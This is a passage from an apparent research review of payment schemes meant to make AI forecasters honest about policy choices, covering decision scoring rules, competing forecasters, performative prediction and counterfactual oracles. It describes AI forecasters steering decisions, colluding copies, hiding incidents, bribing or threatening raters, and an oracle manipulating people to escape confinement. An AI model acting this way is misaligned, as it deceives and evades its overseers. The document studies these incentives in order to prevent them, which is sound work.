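| Bold | 0.90 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.8% |

The government prefers the middle policy, since the bold one breaks the limit. But the middle policy has the same outcome probabilities as a lottery that picks the cautious policy 60% of the time and the bold one 40% of the time. For any report, the forecaster's expected payment under the middle policy is therefore a weighted average of the expected payments under the other two. At least one of the other two must pay at least as much, so no payment formula can make the middle policy the forecaster's strict favourite.

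The government could replace its limit with a large penalty for disaster, but then it would accept more risk whenever the benefit was big enough. It could also have someone else screen out the policies that exceed the limit, and ask the shareholder to choose among the rest.

Chen and colleagues add that if a strictly convex function represents the decision maker's ranking of outcome distributions, a payment can also elicit the full forecast for the recommended option. A decision maker with such a ranking values predictability for its own sake, and if indifferent between two distributions would strictly prefer either to a coin toss between them. The forecaster's preference for predictable options would then do no harm, because the decision maker shares it.

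### A small bonus for accuracy

A government that maximizes expected utility can also get the full forecast from a single adviser if any two of its options differ in expected utility by more than a known amount, Δ. In the scheme Boeken and colleagues propose, utility runs from 0 to 1, and the government pays the adviser the utility of the outcome plus Δ times a strictly proper score, also scaled from 0 to 1. Recommending a worse option lowers the expected utility part of the payment by more than Δ, while a better score can add at most Δ. The adviser therefore earns the most, in expectation, by recommending the best option and forecasting its outcomes honestly.

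For example, if the government knows that A and B differ by more than 0.1, it can add a tenth of a Brier score scaled in this way. The honest forecaster expects 0.6 + 0.076 = 0.676 from A and 0.2 + 0.084 = 0.284 from B. The bonus still favours B slightly because B is more predictable, but A's higher utility outweighs this.

This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which concerns payments that work for every belief the forecaster might hold. Their proof depends on options with equal or nearly equal expected utility, and Boeken and colleagues assume there are none. The bonus is useful mainly when there are more than two outcomes, since the asymmetric rule already elicits the probability of success when there are only two.

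Boeken and colleagues suggest that a decision maker could assume such a gap for a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign. A government seeking advice on AI policy seldom knows in advance whether its options are close, because that is part of what it is asking.

However, a wrong guess about the gap does limited damage. The bonus is worth at most Δ, so the forecaster will never recommend a policy that is more than Δ worse than the best one. A government that pays a bonus of 0.01 without knowing the gap risks losing at most 0.01 in expected utility, and gets an honest and detailed forecast for the policy it adopts. But a small bonus gives the forecaster only a weak incentive, which may not justify much work on the details.

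### Shares in an AI policy

The forecaster cares about whatever the shares pay for. If they pay only for years without a serious incident, the forecaster will recommend a pause whenever it lowers the risk, however serious its drawbacks. The government therefore has to put a value on everything that matters to it, which rewarding rival forecasters for accuracy is meant to avoid.

The best defence of paying for the recommendation is that nobody has to write down a utility function beforehand. The government can wait to see what happens, rate that outcome, and pay the shareholder in proportion to the rating. Rating one actual outcome is also easier than comparing two long lists of possible ones. But the forecaster has to predict the rating, and after three years a different government may be giving it. A forecaster who expects the opposition to win the next election has a reason to recommend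 what the opposition would like.

The lack of honest forecasts for rejected policies matters less for making the choice than for defending it. A government that trusts the recommendation can adopt A without knowing B's prospects. But to persuade a legislature that licensing is worth its cost, it needs to know how much better A is than B. If B is the current policy, past records may provide a fair estimate. Otherwise the government needs another source of evidence, such as choosing a policy at random occasionally.

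Measurement is a harder problem. B, a voluntary reporting scheme, is supposed to bring incidents to light. If the shares pay according to the number of reported incidents, B may look worse than A even if it makes AI safer, and a shareholder will then recommend A. The recommendation is honest about the outcome that determines the payment, because A does lead to fewer reported incidents.

An AI model that can act in other ways has a further reason to interfere, because hiding incidents would raise the value of its shares. Oracles were appealing partly because they would have no goals of their own, but a share in the outcome gives an oracle one. However, shares never reward an AI for a result that the government rates as a disaster, whereas a forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain from a disaster it predicted.

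The government can also let an adviser's report influence the decision but not the evaluation that determines that adviser's pay, as Della Penna (2026) proposes in *Beyond Self-Resolution*. Perfect separation is seldom possible, so Della Penna calculates how much imperfect separation can weaken the incentive for honesty. If the payment can vary by at most L, and the adviser's influence or the evaluator's bias can change the probability of a favourable evaluation by at most ε, the advantage of honest advice shrinks by at most 2Lε.

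With one fixed share, L is 1 and recommending A is worth 0.4 more than recommending B, so honesty remains the best strategy for any leak below 0.2. If the two policies had success chances of 0.55 and 0.50, the leak would have to be below 0.025. Larger payments don't help, because they raise the rewards for honesty and manipulation in the same proportion. Replacing the ordinary evaluation with an independent audit in a random half of cases halves the leak. This bound doesn't cover a policy that itself hides incidents, because that effect comes from the decision rather than the report.

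Larger payments do help when the forecaster has a separate interest in the choice. Suppose an adviser with ties to an AI developer would lose 1 if the government introduced licensing (option A). One share makes A worth only 0.4 more than B, so the adviser recommends B. Three shares make A worth 1.2 more, which outweighs the loss, so the adviser recommends A. Boutilier instead proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the choice goes against their interests. The government needs to know the size of the adviser's stake to set either payment correctly.

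## Scoring forecasters against each other or against measured uncertainty

When the adopted policy has a chance p of success and the forecaster reports f, the expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where the first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the uncertainty of the outcome. A forecaster gains from steering the choice only because the uncertainty term is smaller for some policies than for others. Othman and Sandholm add a success bonus that outweighs this difference, while other methods remove it. Hudson subtracts the score of a rival forecaster, who faces the same uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from repeated decisions and subtract the estimate.

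### Paying each forecaster for beating the others

In Hudson's scheme, the government asks at least two forecasters for a full set of conditional forecasts. It then pays forecaster i

s(fᵢ, y) − the average of s(fⱼ, y) over all the other forecasters j

where fᵢ is i's forecast for the policy the government adopts, y is the outcome, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The payments always add up to zero, hence the name zero-sum scoring.

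A forecaster can't change a rival's forecast, so subtracting the rival's score doesn't affect which report is best once the policy is settled. But it does affect which policy the forecaster would like the government to adopt. Two honest forecasters with the same beliefs each expect a Brier score of −0.24 under licensing (A) and −0.16 under voluntary reporting (B). The difference between their scores is zero under either policy, so neither has a reason to prefer B.

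A similar subtraction makes steering profitable in decision markets. It is harmless here because Hudson assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, so an honest rival is equally accurate about every policy.

The government also needs a rule for choosing when the forecasts disagree. Hudson's main result uses an "optimistic" version of the max rule, in which the government takes the most favorable forecast for each policy and adopts the policy whose forecast is highest. With two forecasters, some possible reports compare as follows.

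| First forecaster (A, B) | Second forecaster (A, B) | Policy adopted | First expects | Second expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.2 | B | −0.25 | 0.25 |

If both forecasters understate A at 0.1, the government adopts B and both score zero. Either of them can then report 0.6 for A, which gets A adopted, and gain 0.25 while the other loses 0.25. If both overstate B at 0.7, either can report 0.2 instead. The government still adopts B because of the other's 0.7, and the honest forecaster again gains 0.25. Neither pair of false reports is therefore an equilibrium, which is a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own.

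Hudson proves that the same holds for any number of policies and outcomes. An honest forecaster's expected score is at least as high as every rival's, whichever policy the government adopts. Any forecaster can therefore secure an expected payment of at least zero by reporting honestly. Since the payments add up to zero, every forecaster expects exactly zero in equilibrium, so a set of reports is not an equilibrium if any forecaster could expect more than zero by changing their report.

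Suppose some forecast is better than the true prospects of the best policy. The government will then adopt a policy whose highest forecast is too optimistic. Another forecaster can report the truth about that policy and expect to outscore the exaggerator. This doesn't change the choice, because the government ignores the lower forecast. So no equilibrium contains such a forecast. Now suppose a forecaster understates the best policy's prospects. Another forecaster can report them truthfully, and because no other forecast is higher, the government adopts that policy and the honest forecaster again expects to outscore the dishonest one. In every equilibrium, therefore, the government adopts the best policy and all the forecasters are honest about it.

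This gives the government more than it can get by paying a single adviser for a recommendation. It learns the full range of probabilities for the adopted policy, including the chance of a disaster, not just the expected utility. It also doesn't have to assign numerical values to outcomes, because Hudson's proof requires only a consistent ranking of forecasts. That ranking can include a strict limit on the risk of disaster, which no payment to a single adviser can accommodate.

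### Forecasts for the rejected policies

A forecaster can tell a small lie about a rejected policy without penalty, but a rival can exploit a large one. Suppose both forecasters report 0.6 for A, and one of them misstates B. The other could report just over 0.6 for B, which would get B adopted and make the payment depend on whose forecast for B was closer. Under the Brier score, the rival gains from this if the liar's error is larger than the gap between the two policies' true probabilities.

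If B's true chance is 0.55, equilibrium forecasts must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, but if it is 0.2, they can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The log score penalizes false certainty more heavily, but when the true chance is 0.2 it rules out only forecasts below about 0.016. The government therefore learns a good deal about close competitors but very little about much worse policies.

Hudson also describes a rule that strictly rewards honesty about every policy. The government adopts a policy on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise adopts the best. This guarantees a test of any lie that a rival doesn't share. However, the slightest error or noise in a forecast also counts as a disagreement, so the government could end up adopting almost any policy. Under the optimistic rule, by contrast, small errors usually lead to a policy close to the best.

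### Averaging the forecasts

A government whose advisers disagree might be reluctant to act on the most hopeful forecast, because it would be ignoring the other advisers. Hudson shows that a government with two forecasters can average their forecasts instead, if its preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same third option. A government that maximizes expected utility meets this condition, but one that sets a strict limit on risk does not.

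With three or more forecasters, averaging their forecasts can fail. Suppose three forecasters believe that A has a 0.9 chance of success and B a 0.6 chance, but all of them report 0 for A and 0.6 for B. One forecaster acting alone can raise A's average to at most 1/3 and lower B's to no less than 0.4, so the government still adopts B. Two acting together could get A adopted and profit at the third's expense, and Hudson proves that forecasters will again be honest about the best policy if they can form such coalitions. Alternatively, the government could pick one forecaster at random and adopt the policy that forecaster rates higher, so that anyone who deviates has a chance of getting A adopted. But the rest of the theory needs only two forecasters, so Hudson sees little reason to use more in the longer account, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*.

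### Searching through many versions of a policy

"Licensing" could mean many different laws, and a vague option leaves forecasters room to influence which version the government enacts. Precise options avoid this, but there may be very many, since a licensing law with ten optional provisions has 1,024 versions.

Hudson shows that the government can find the best version with ten comparisons. It splits the versions into two halves, perhaps those with and without a particular provision, and asks the forecasters what would happen if it continued the search within each half. It keeps the better half and repeats the process. The forecasters can work backwards from the end of the search, so their forecast for each half is the forecast for the best version in it.

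A shortcut needs only one comparison. A forecaster paid only for accuracy predicts which version the search would select, and the competing forecasters compare that version with all the others taken together. Both methods save the government work, but the forecasters still have to know which of the 1,024 versions is best.

### Drawing lots among acceptable policies

With a single forecaster, Chen and colleagues' lottery must give every policy some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. Hudson proves that with competing forecasters, the government can limit the lottery to policies it would be willing to adopt if it knew the truth. It still gets honest forecasts for all of those policies and chooses each with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth.

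Suppose the government is also considering policy C, which would repeal all existing AI safety rules, and both forecasters give C a 1% chance of avoiding a serious incident. The government excludes any policy if the higher of its two forecasts is below 15%, so there is no risk that it adopts C. It then adopts A with 95% probability and B with 5%. The forecasters could try to keep B out of the lottery by both reporting 10% for it, but either could then report 20%, bring B back in and expect a small gain.

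Hudson's scheme also doesn't divide payments by the probability of the draw, so they stay small and the government needn't know its exact probabilities. But forecasters have only a weak incentive to report honestly on policies that the government rarely adopts. Reporting 0.3 for B instead of 0.2 costs a forecaster 0.01 under Chen and colleagues' scheme, but only a twentieth of that under Hudson's.

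### Is zero-sum scoring the only solution?

Hudson proves that a symmetric scoring rule can work for every possible ranking of forecasts only if it is zero-sum, apart from an added payment that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* adds the condition that honesty must be strictly best whichever policy the government adopts. Without this condition, a designer could alter the payments for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium.

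Hudson concludes that training AI models is unlikely to create incentives for honesty by accident. This is plausible for training that rewards accuracy alone. But the theorem does not cover asymmetric payments such as Othman and Sandholm's, or payments based on several outcomes, so methods other than zero-sum scoring can also reward honesty.

### Forecasters who know different things

The scheme's main weakness is its assumption that all the forecasters know the same truth. Suppose both forecasters believe that A has a 0.6 chance of success, but one has discovered that B's chance is 0.5 while the other still thinks it is 0.2. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the government adopts A and the forecaster earns nothing. By reporting just over 0.6 for B, the forecaster can get B adopted and expect to gain about 0.08. Traders can manipulate a decision market in the same way, with the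 old price in place of the rival's outdated belief.

Scoring a forecaster against an uninformed rival also fails to deter misreporting. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example in which one forecaster assigns every outcome the same probability under every option. For a yes-or-no outcome, its expected Brier score is always −0.25, so subtracting that score doesn't change the other forecaster's preference for predictable policies. If the government averages the forecasts, the informed forecaster expects a score of 0.01 from reporting honestly and 0.09 from understating the probability under A as 0.1.

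The optimistic rule also has a problem when a forecaster is sincerely mistaken. If one forecaster wrongly believes that B has a 0.7 chance, the government will adopt B even if the other honestly reports 0.2. The better-informed forecaster could prevent this by reporting more than 0.7 for A, but has no incentive to, because that forecaster expects to gain 0.25 if the government adopts B.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists. One obstacle is a selection effect. The government's choice depends on the other forecasters' reports, so it is evidence of what they know. Each forecaster therefore does best by reporting the chance of success given that the government chooses the policy, which may differ from the chance they would give without taking that choice into account.

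Hudson conjectures that some rule could lead forecasters to share their information if they made repeated public forecasts and learned from one another. But a forecaster might lie in an early round to mislead rivals and gain from their mistakes later. Hudson also hopes that equally capable AI models will hold similar beliefs, which would make it hard to find a policy on which a rival is wrong and leave little to gain from doing so. In Hudson's training experiments, slightly different forecasts from the same small neural network did not lead to dishonesty, but Hudson does not expect this hope to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

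The payments may encourage forecasters to learn different things. When they all know the same things, each expects to earn zero from the scoring, so a fixed fee is the only reward for taking part. To earn more, a forecaster has to learn something the rivals don't know, which also makes steering the choice profitable.

### Copies of one model and collusion

Using two copies of one AI model seems to solve the problem of private information, because the copies would have the same beliefs. But Hudson's argument also requires each copy to treat the other's report as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. If a copy instead followed evidential decision theory and realized that the other reasons just as it does, it would take its own lie as a sign that the other was telling the same lie. It would then expect a payment of zero whatever it reported, so the scheme would give it no reason to be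 honest. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that a model follows causal decision theory and keeps doing so.

The same thing happens if two human forecasters agree to pool their earnings. The pool is always zero, so they lose nothing by lying together, and even a slight interest in the choice could decide what they report. Suppose they both work with a developer that dislikes licensing. They can both report just under 0.2 for A, and the government will adopt B. If they keep their earnings separate, either could gain about 0.16 by breaking the agreement, so it will hold only if each values B's adoption more than that or they can punish a defector. A forecaster who values B's adoption that much doesn't need a partner, because reporting just over 0.6 for B gets it adopted at an expected loss of about 0.16. Raising the stakes makes both kinds of steering more expensive, but it doesn't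 affect forecasters who pool their earnings.

Zero-sum scoring also assumes that forecasters can influence the world only through their forecasts. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, one reader imagined a forecaster who bribes the likely winner of an election to drop out and then bets on the opponent. Hudson agreed that a forecaster able to act in other ways would have an incentive to do this. A forecaster gains no advantage by making the world more or less predictable in general, because that affects every forecaster's score equally, but does gain one by causing an event that no other forecaster predicted.

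### Could two forecasters do something simpler?

Oesterheld objected to an early version of Hudson's scheme, arguing that two forecasters allow an easier arrangement. One has a share in the outcome and recommends a policy, and the other is scored for accuracy on that policy alone. Both have reason to be honest even if they know different things.

Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring doesn't require the government to specify its utility function. He argued that if people could write down what they want an AI to pursue, they could train it to pursue that and would not need forecasts. Hudson also thinks it is safer for a person to choose after seeing the possible outcomes than for a formula to determine the choice, because a formula may consistently push towards outcomes with overlooked drawbacks.

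Oesterheld answered that the government only needs to rate the one outcome that occurs. If a forecaster's success depends on how people judge long lists of possible outcomes, it may also look for policies whose forecasts make a good impression. On the first point, Hudson warns in a longer account that an AI rewarded according to a later rating could bribe or threaten the rater.

Oesterheld's arrangement seems the better choice for a government whose forecasters have different information, since Hudson's guarantee doesn't apply in that case. Hudson's scheme has the advantage when the forecasters have the same information and the government cannot trust the later rating. Oesterheld also acknowledged that Hudson's scheme can serve preferences other than expected utility, though he did not consider this very important.

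### Subtracting measured uncertainty

Someone who makes the same kind of decision many times needs only one forecaster to remove the bonus for predictability. Suppose an agency decides whether each new AI model needs a long or a short safety test, and a forecaster gives the chance of a trouble-free first year after each kind of test. Boeken and colleagues would penalize the forecaster only for the error, (f − p)², averaged over the options the agency actually uses. They call this average the performative divergence.

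Nobody knows p, so the agency has to estimate the charge from its results. If it uses an option n times and a share m of those cases succeed, the estimate is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

(m − f)² alone would be too high on average, because m varies around p by chance. The second term corrects for this exactly. The agency needs at least two cases for each option, because it cannot estimate how much outcomes vary from a single case. If it uses several options, it averages their estimates, weighting each by its number of cases.

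With two cases, the formula reduces to the product of the two errors, (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f), where f is the forecast and each y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If p is the probability of success, each error averages p − f, so if the cases are independent, the product averages (p − f)². An honest forecast of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.16 if both cases succeed, −0.24 if only one does, and 0.36 if both fail.

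| Results of the two cases | Probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One succeeds | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The average penalty is zero. It is also zero for an honest forecast of 0.2, so the more predictable option no longer has an advantage. A forecaster who reported 0.1 for an option with a 0.6 chance of success would receive an average penalty of 0.25.

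The individual charges are noisy. For the honest forecast of 0.6, their standard deviation is 0.24 with two cases and about 0.04 with ten. Boeken and colleagues point out that the noise does not change the best report, provided the estimate is right on average. In simulations with 2 to 46 cases, their estimate was right on average, while a simpler one that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities was biased in small samples. For numerical outcomes, such as the cost of an incident, they give a version that measures uncertainty by how far apart the observed outcomes are.

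Unlike the Brier score, the divergence score gives forecasters an incentive to be honest about the options in use, whatever decision rule the agency follows. If a forecaster has to exaggerate the forecast for B from 0.2 to 0.3 to get B adopted, the divergence score's penalty is 0.01 for the exaggerated forecast and zero for the honest one.

But the forecaster is now indifferent to which option the agency chooses. Suppose the long test has a 0.6 chance of success and the short test a 0.2 chance. Under the max rule, a forecaster who reports 0.1 for the long test and 0.2 for the short one gets the short test adopted, and the expected charge is zero, the same as for an honest report. There is no rival here who would gain by exposing the lie, as there is in Hudson's scheme.

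The agency can give every option some chance of being chosen, which makes honesty about all of them strictly best. If the long test still had a 5% chance despite its poor forecast, the lie would lower the forecaster's expected score by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. As in Hudson's lottery, the agency doesn't have to know the exact probabilities, because the formula doesn't divide by them. Alternatively, it can add a small bonus for each success. Under the plain Brier score, this bonus must be at least 1 to outweigh the incentive to favor options that predictably fail, but once that incentive is gone, any bonus above zero makes the forecaster prefer the better option.

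The larger difficulty for AI policy is finding independent cases. A national licensing law produces only one outcome. If several regions adopted the same law, a single dangerous model could cause incidents in all of them, so their results would tend to be correlated. When the correlation between any two cases is r, the average charge becomes (f − p)² + r × p(1 − p), however many cases there are. With a correlation of 0.5, an honest forecaster would expect a charge of 0.12 under licensing and 0.08 under voluntary reporting, so half of the original reward for steering would return.

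## Forecasts that change the outcome as well as the choice

Suppose the government has already adopted licensing and asks how likely it is that most large AI developers will comply. The forecast can no longer influence that choice, but it can still affect the outcome. A developer that waits for licences while its rivals ignore them will fall behind, so a published forecast of weak compliance gives every developer a reason not to comply. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

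Steering is a special case in which the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the decision maker's choice. In the compliance example, the published number changes the outcome even though the policy is settled.

### Forecasts that stay accurate after publication

Write r(f) for the chance of the event once people have read the forecast f. A fixed point is a forecast for which r(f) = f, so it is still accurate after its own influence is taken into account. If r changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI model forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

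r(f) = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The results for some possible forecasts are as follows.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. Under the Brier score, the optimal forecast here is 1. The model would forecast a certain bank run and thereby make one very likely, even though a forecast of 0.1 would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe.

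A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better against the outcome probabilities that it brought about. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this is the same as being a fixed point, so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all stable and 1 is not. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the data that a stable predictor induces cannot refute it. That makes stability a reasonable standard of honesty, but a stable forecast can still lead to a bad outcome, as with the forecast of 0.9, which is honest but would probably ruin the bank. A stable forecast can also score badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for stable predictions end up at the one with the worst expected loss.

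### Why the best-paid forecast is usually wrong

The bank example might suggest that the trouble comes from having several fixed points. It also arises with only one. Suppose the chance that most developers comply with licensing is

r(f) = 0.6 + 0.25(f − 0.5)

This is a version of a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues. The only fixed point is about 0.633, where the expected Brier score is −0.232. If the forecaster reports 0.70 instead, the chance of compliance rises to 0.65 and the expected score to −0.230.

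The gain is small, but the reason for it is general. Slightly overstating an honest forecast adds almost nothing to the expected Brier penalty, because the penalty for error grows with the square of the error. The overstatement also moves the true chance a little further from one half, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the expected penalty in direct proportion to the overstatement. Some exaggeration therefore always improves the expected score, unless the honest forecast is exactly one half or small changes in the forecast do not affect the true chance.

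Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any number between 0 and 1, they construct a response whose only fixed point is that number, but under which another forecast scores better. They also show that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point is zero.

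### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome and on the shape of the curve G, the honest forecaster's expected score. For a yes-or-no event, an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

f − r(f) = r′(f) × G′(f)/G″(f)

The left side is the error. On the right, r′ is the influence of the forecast, G′ is the steepness of the curve and G″ is its curvature. The forecaster gains more from making the outcome more predictable when the curve is steep, while inaccuracy lowers the score more when the curve bends sharply. Under the Brier score, G′/G″ is f − 0.5, so the error in the compliance example is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

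Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for any number of outcomes. The error is at most the influence times the steepness, divided by the curvature. For a yes-or-no event, the bound is half the influence under the Brier score and about 0.22 times the influence under the log score.

A forecast can have a small error and still be far from the fixed point. Suppose developers respond to the forecast f so that the chance of compliance is 0.024 + 0.97f for forecasts up to 0.8, and 0.8 for anything higher. The only fixed point is 0.8, with an expected Brier score of −0.16. A forecaster who reports a zero chance of compliance lowers the actual chance to 0.024 and expects a better score of −0.024. The forecaster's record will look excellent because the forecast is off by only 0.024, but the forecast has ruined a policy that would probably have worked with a forecast of 0.8.

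Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to see how large the errors typically are. In each run, they randomly chose how the five probabilities respond to the forecast, then computed the optimal forecast under a rescaled Brier score. They excluded 52 of the 1,000 runs because they took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the optimal forecast differed from the probabilities it produced by 0.100 on average, with a median of 0.076. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.152, with a median of 0.092. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so an error of 0.1 could mean overstating one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understating another's by the same amount.

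The simulated forecasts were very influential. Judging by the published averages, a change in the forecast could typically shift the outcome probabilities by up to 56% as much. Few policy forecasts have that much influence, so a government should probably expect smaller errors. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence.

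### Changing the payment

For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error as small as they want by choosing a curve whose steepness is always small relative to its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, proportional to e^(Kf), which keeps the error to at most the influence divided by K. If the influence is at most 0.5, a government that wants an error of no more than 0.01 can set K to 50.

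The drawback is that the penalty for an error varies enormously with the true chance. With K at 50, the score penalizes the same small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI model trained on such a score might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

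The exponential rule also favours the highest fixed point. In the bank example, the forecaster would choose a forecast near 0.9 if asked for the chance of a run. If asked for the chance that the bank stays safe, it would again choose a forecast near 0.9, which implies a chance of a run near 0.1. Whoever words the question therefore decides which self-fulfilling forecast the forecaster prefers.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small. The forecaster can distort the forecast slightly in a direction that barely affects the score, and the response to the forecast may then shift the outcome in a direction that raises the score. When the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

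Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also considers audits, which add an expected penalty that grows with the gap between the report and the true probability. Under a strictly proper rule, this reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. In the compliance example, a penalty equal to the square of the gap would lower the best report from 0.70 to about 0.66. A fixed salary with the same audit does make honesty optimal, because the forecaster can then influence only the penalty. But the auditor has to detect misreporting without knowing the true probability, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

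### Forecasting each response separately

The government can change the question it asks instead of the payment. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a stylized Covid-19 forecast. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many. Every forecast is therefore off by at least 0.5, and no fixed point exists because the officials' response jumps at one half.

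The problem disappears if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each response. Suppose a disease is certain to infect many people if officials don't impose distancing, and certain not to if they do. Officials who read both forecasts impose distancing, and both forecasts remain correct.

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional target forecast-invariant if publishing the forecast doesn't change it. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the condition, and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. Conversely, they prove that if the causal diagram leaves any other connection open, some situation that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

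Specifying the policy often doesn't stop the forecast from affecting the outcome. Suppose licensing has a 0.7 chance of preventing serious incidents if the licensing agency is well staffed and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. The legislature will pay for more staff only if the forecast for licensing is below 0.6. A forecast below 0.6 then makes the true chance 0.7, and any other forecast makes it 0.5, so no forecast for licensing can be correct. A forecaster paid by the Brier score would report just under 0.6, knowing that the true chance would be 0.7. If the government instead asks for separate forecasts for licensing with a well-staffed agency and with a poorly staffed one, it can get correct forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5.

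Adding conditions is harder when someone other than the decision-maker responds to the forecast. The government could ask for the chance of an incident if it adopts licensing and most developers comply. This removes the forecast's influence through compliance, but the government still needs to know how likely compliance is, and a forecast of that also influences whether developers comply. The extra condition can also create a selection effect. If developers comply mainly when their own tests alarm them, widespread compliance is a sign of danger, and licensing will look less effective than it is. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

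### Steering remains

Even when conditioning removes all direct influence, the forecaster can still gain by steering the choice towards a more predictable option. Choosing at random does not by itself prevent this.

Boeken and colleagues prove that scores such as Brier's cannot guarantee an honest forecast even for the adopted option. Their proof also covers targets that do not depend on the forecast and decision rules that give every option a nonzero probability. It does not contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because Chen and colleagues' scheme divides each score by the probability of the option drawn, while the proof concerns scores without this correction.

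One of Boeken and colleagues' examples shows the effect of the division. The stronger of two policies has a 0.5 chance of success and the weaker a 0.25 chance. One time in three, the government tosses a coin to choose between them. Otherwise, it adopts the stronger policy unless the forecast is at most 0.4 for that policy and at least 0.4 for the weaker one, in which case it adopts the weaker one.

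| Report for the stronger policy | Report for the weaker policy | Expected Brier score | Expected score after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.240 | −0.438 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.218 | −0.470 |

The division makes the forecaster lose by misstating its forecasts for both policies. Without it, the forecaster would gain, because the misstatements make the more predictable policy likely to be chosen.

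The division corrects only for the forecast's influence on the draw. If the forecast for licensing also affects compliance, the expected score under licensing still depends on that effect, so a forecaster gains by exaggerating, just as when licensing was the only policy. A government that makes many similar decisions could use the divergence score instead. This score penalizes only the error, so it also removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it leaves the forecaster indifferent between fixed points.

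### Hiding the forecast

A government can also keep some forecasts secret so that they have no effect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an AI model so capable that it might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it from confinement. With some small probability, there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer and an automatic system scores the forecast once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the model receives a reward of zero and is shut down before anyone reads its answer.

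In the design Armstrong and O'Rourke call a counterfactual oracle, the model can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so influencing readers can't increase its reward. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, its best answer is its honest forecast of what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

To test the idea, researchers trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, each company's profit was a fixed number. When investors could read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its error in the public cases did not fall to zero. For a company that would earn 6 with the forecast hidden, the network correctly predicted 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate once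 published.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that become self-negating prophecies. A government asking about AI incidents wants to know what will happen if nobody heeds the warning, so that it can act. But a government deciding how many inspectors to hire needs to know how many developers will comply after reading the forecast.

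The design is also hard to use for policy choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. A government would likewise sometimes have to adopt licensing without seeing the forecast for it. It could do this by hiding the forecasts one time in ten and tossing a coin between the policies in those cases. Each policy would then have the same chance of being tested, so the government wouldn't need to divide the scores, and the forecaster could influence neither the choice nor the public. However, the government would make one decision in ten at random and would have to keep the forecasts secret for three years.

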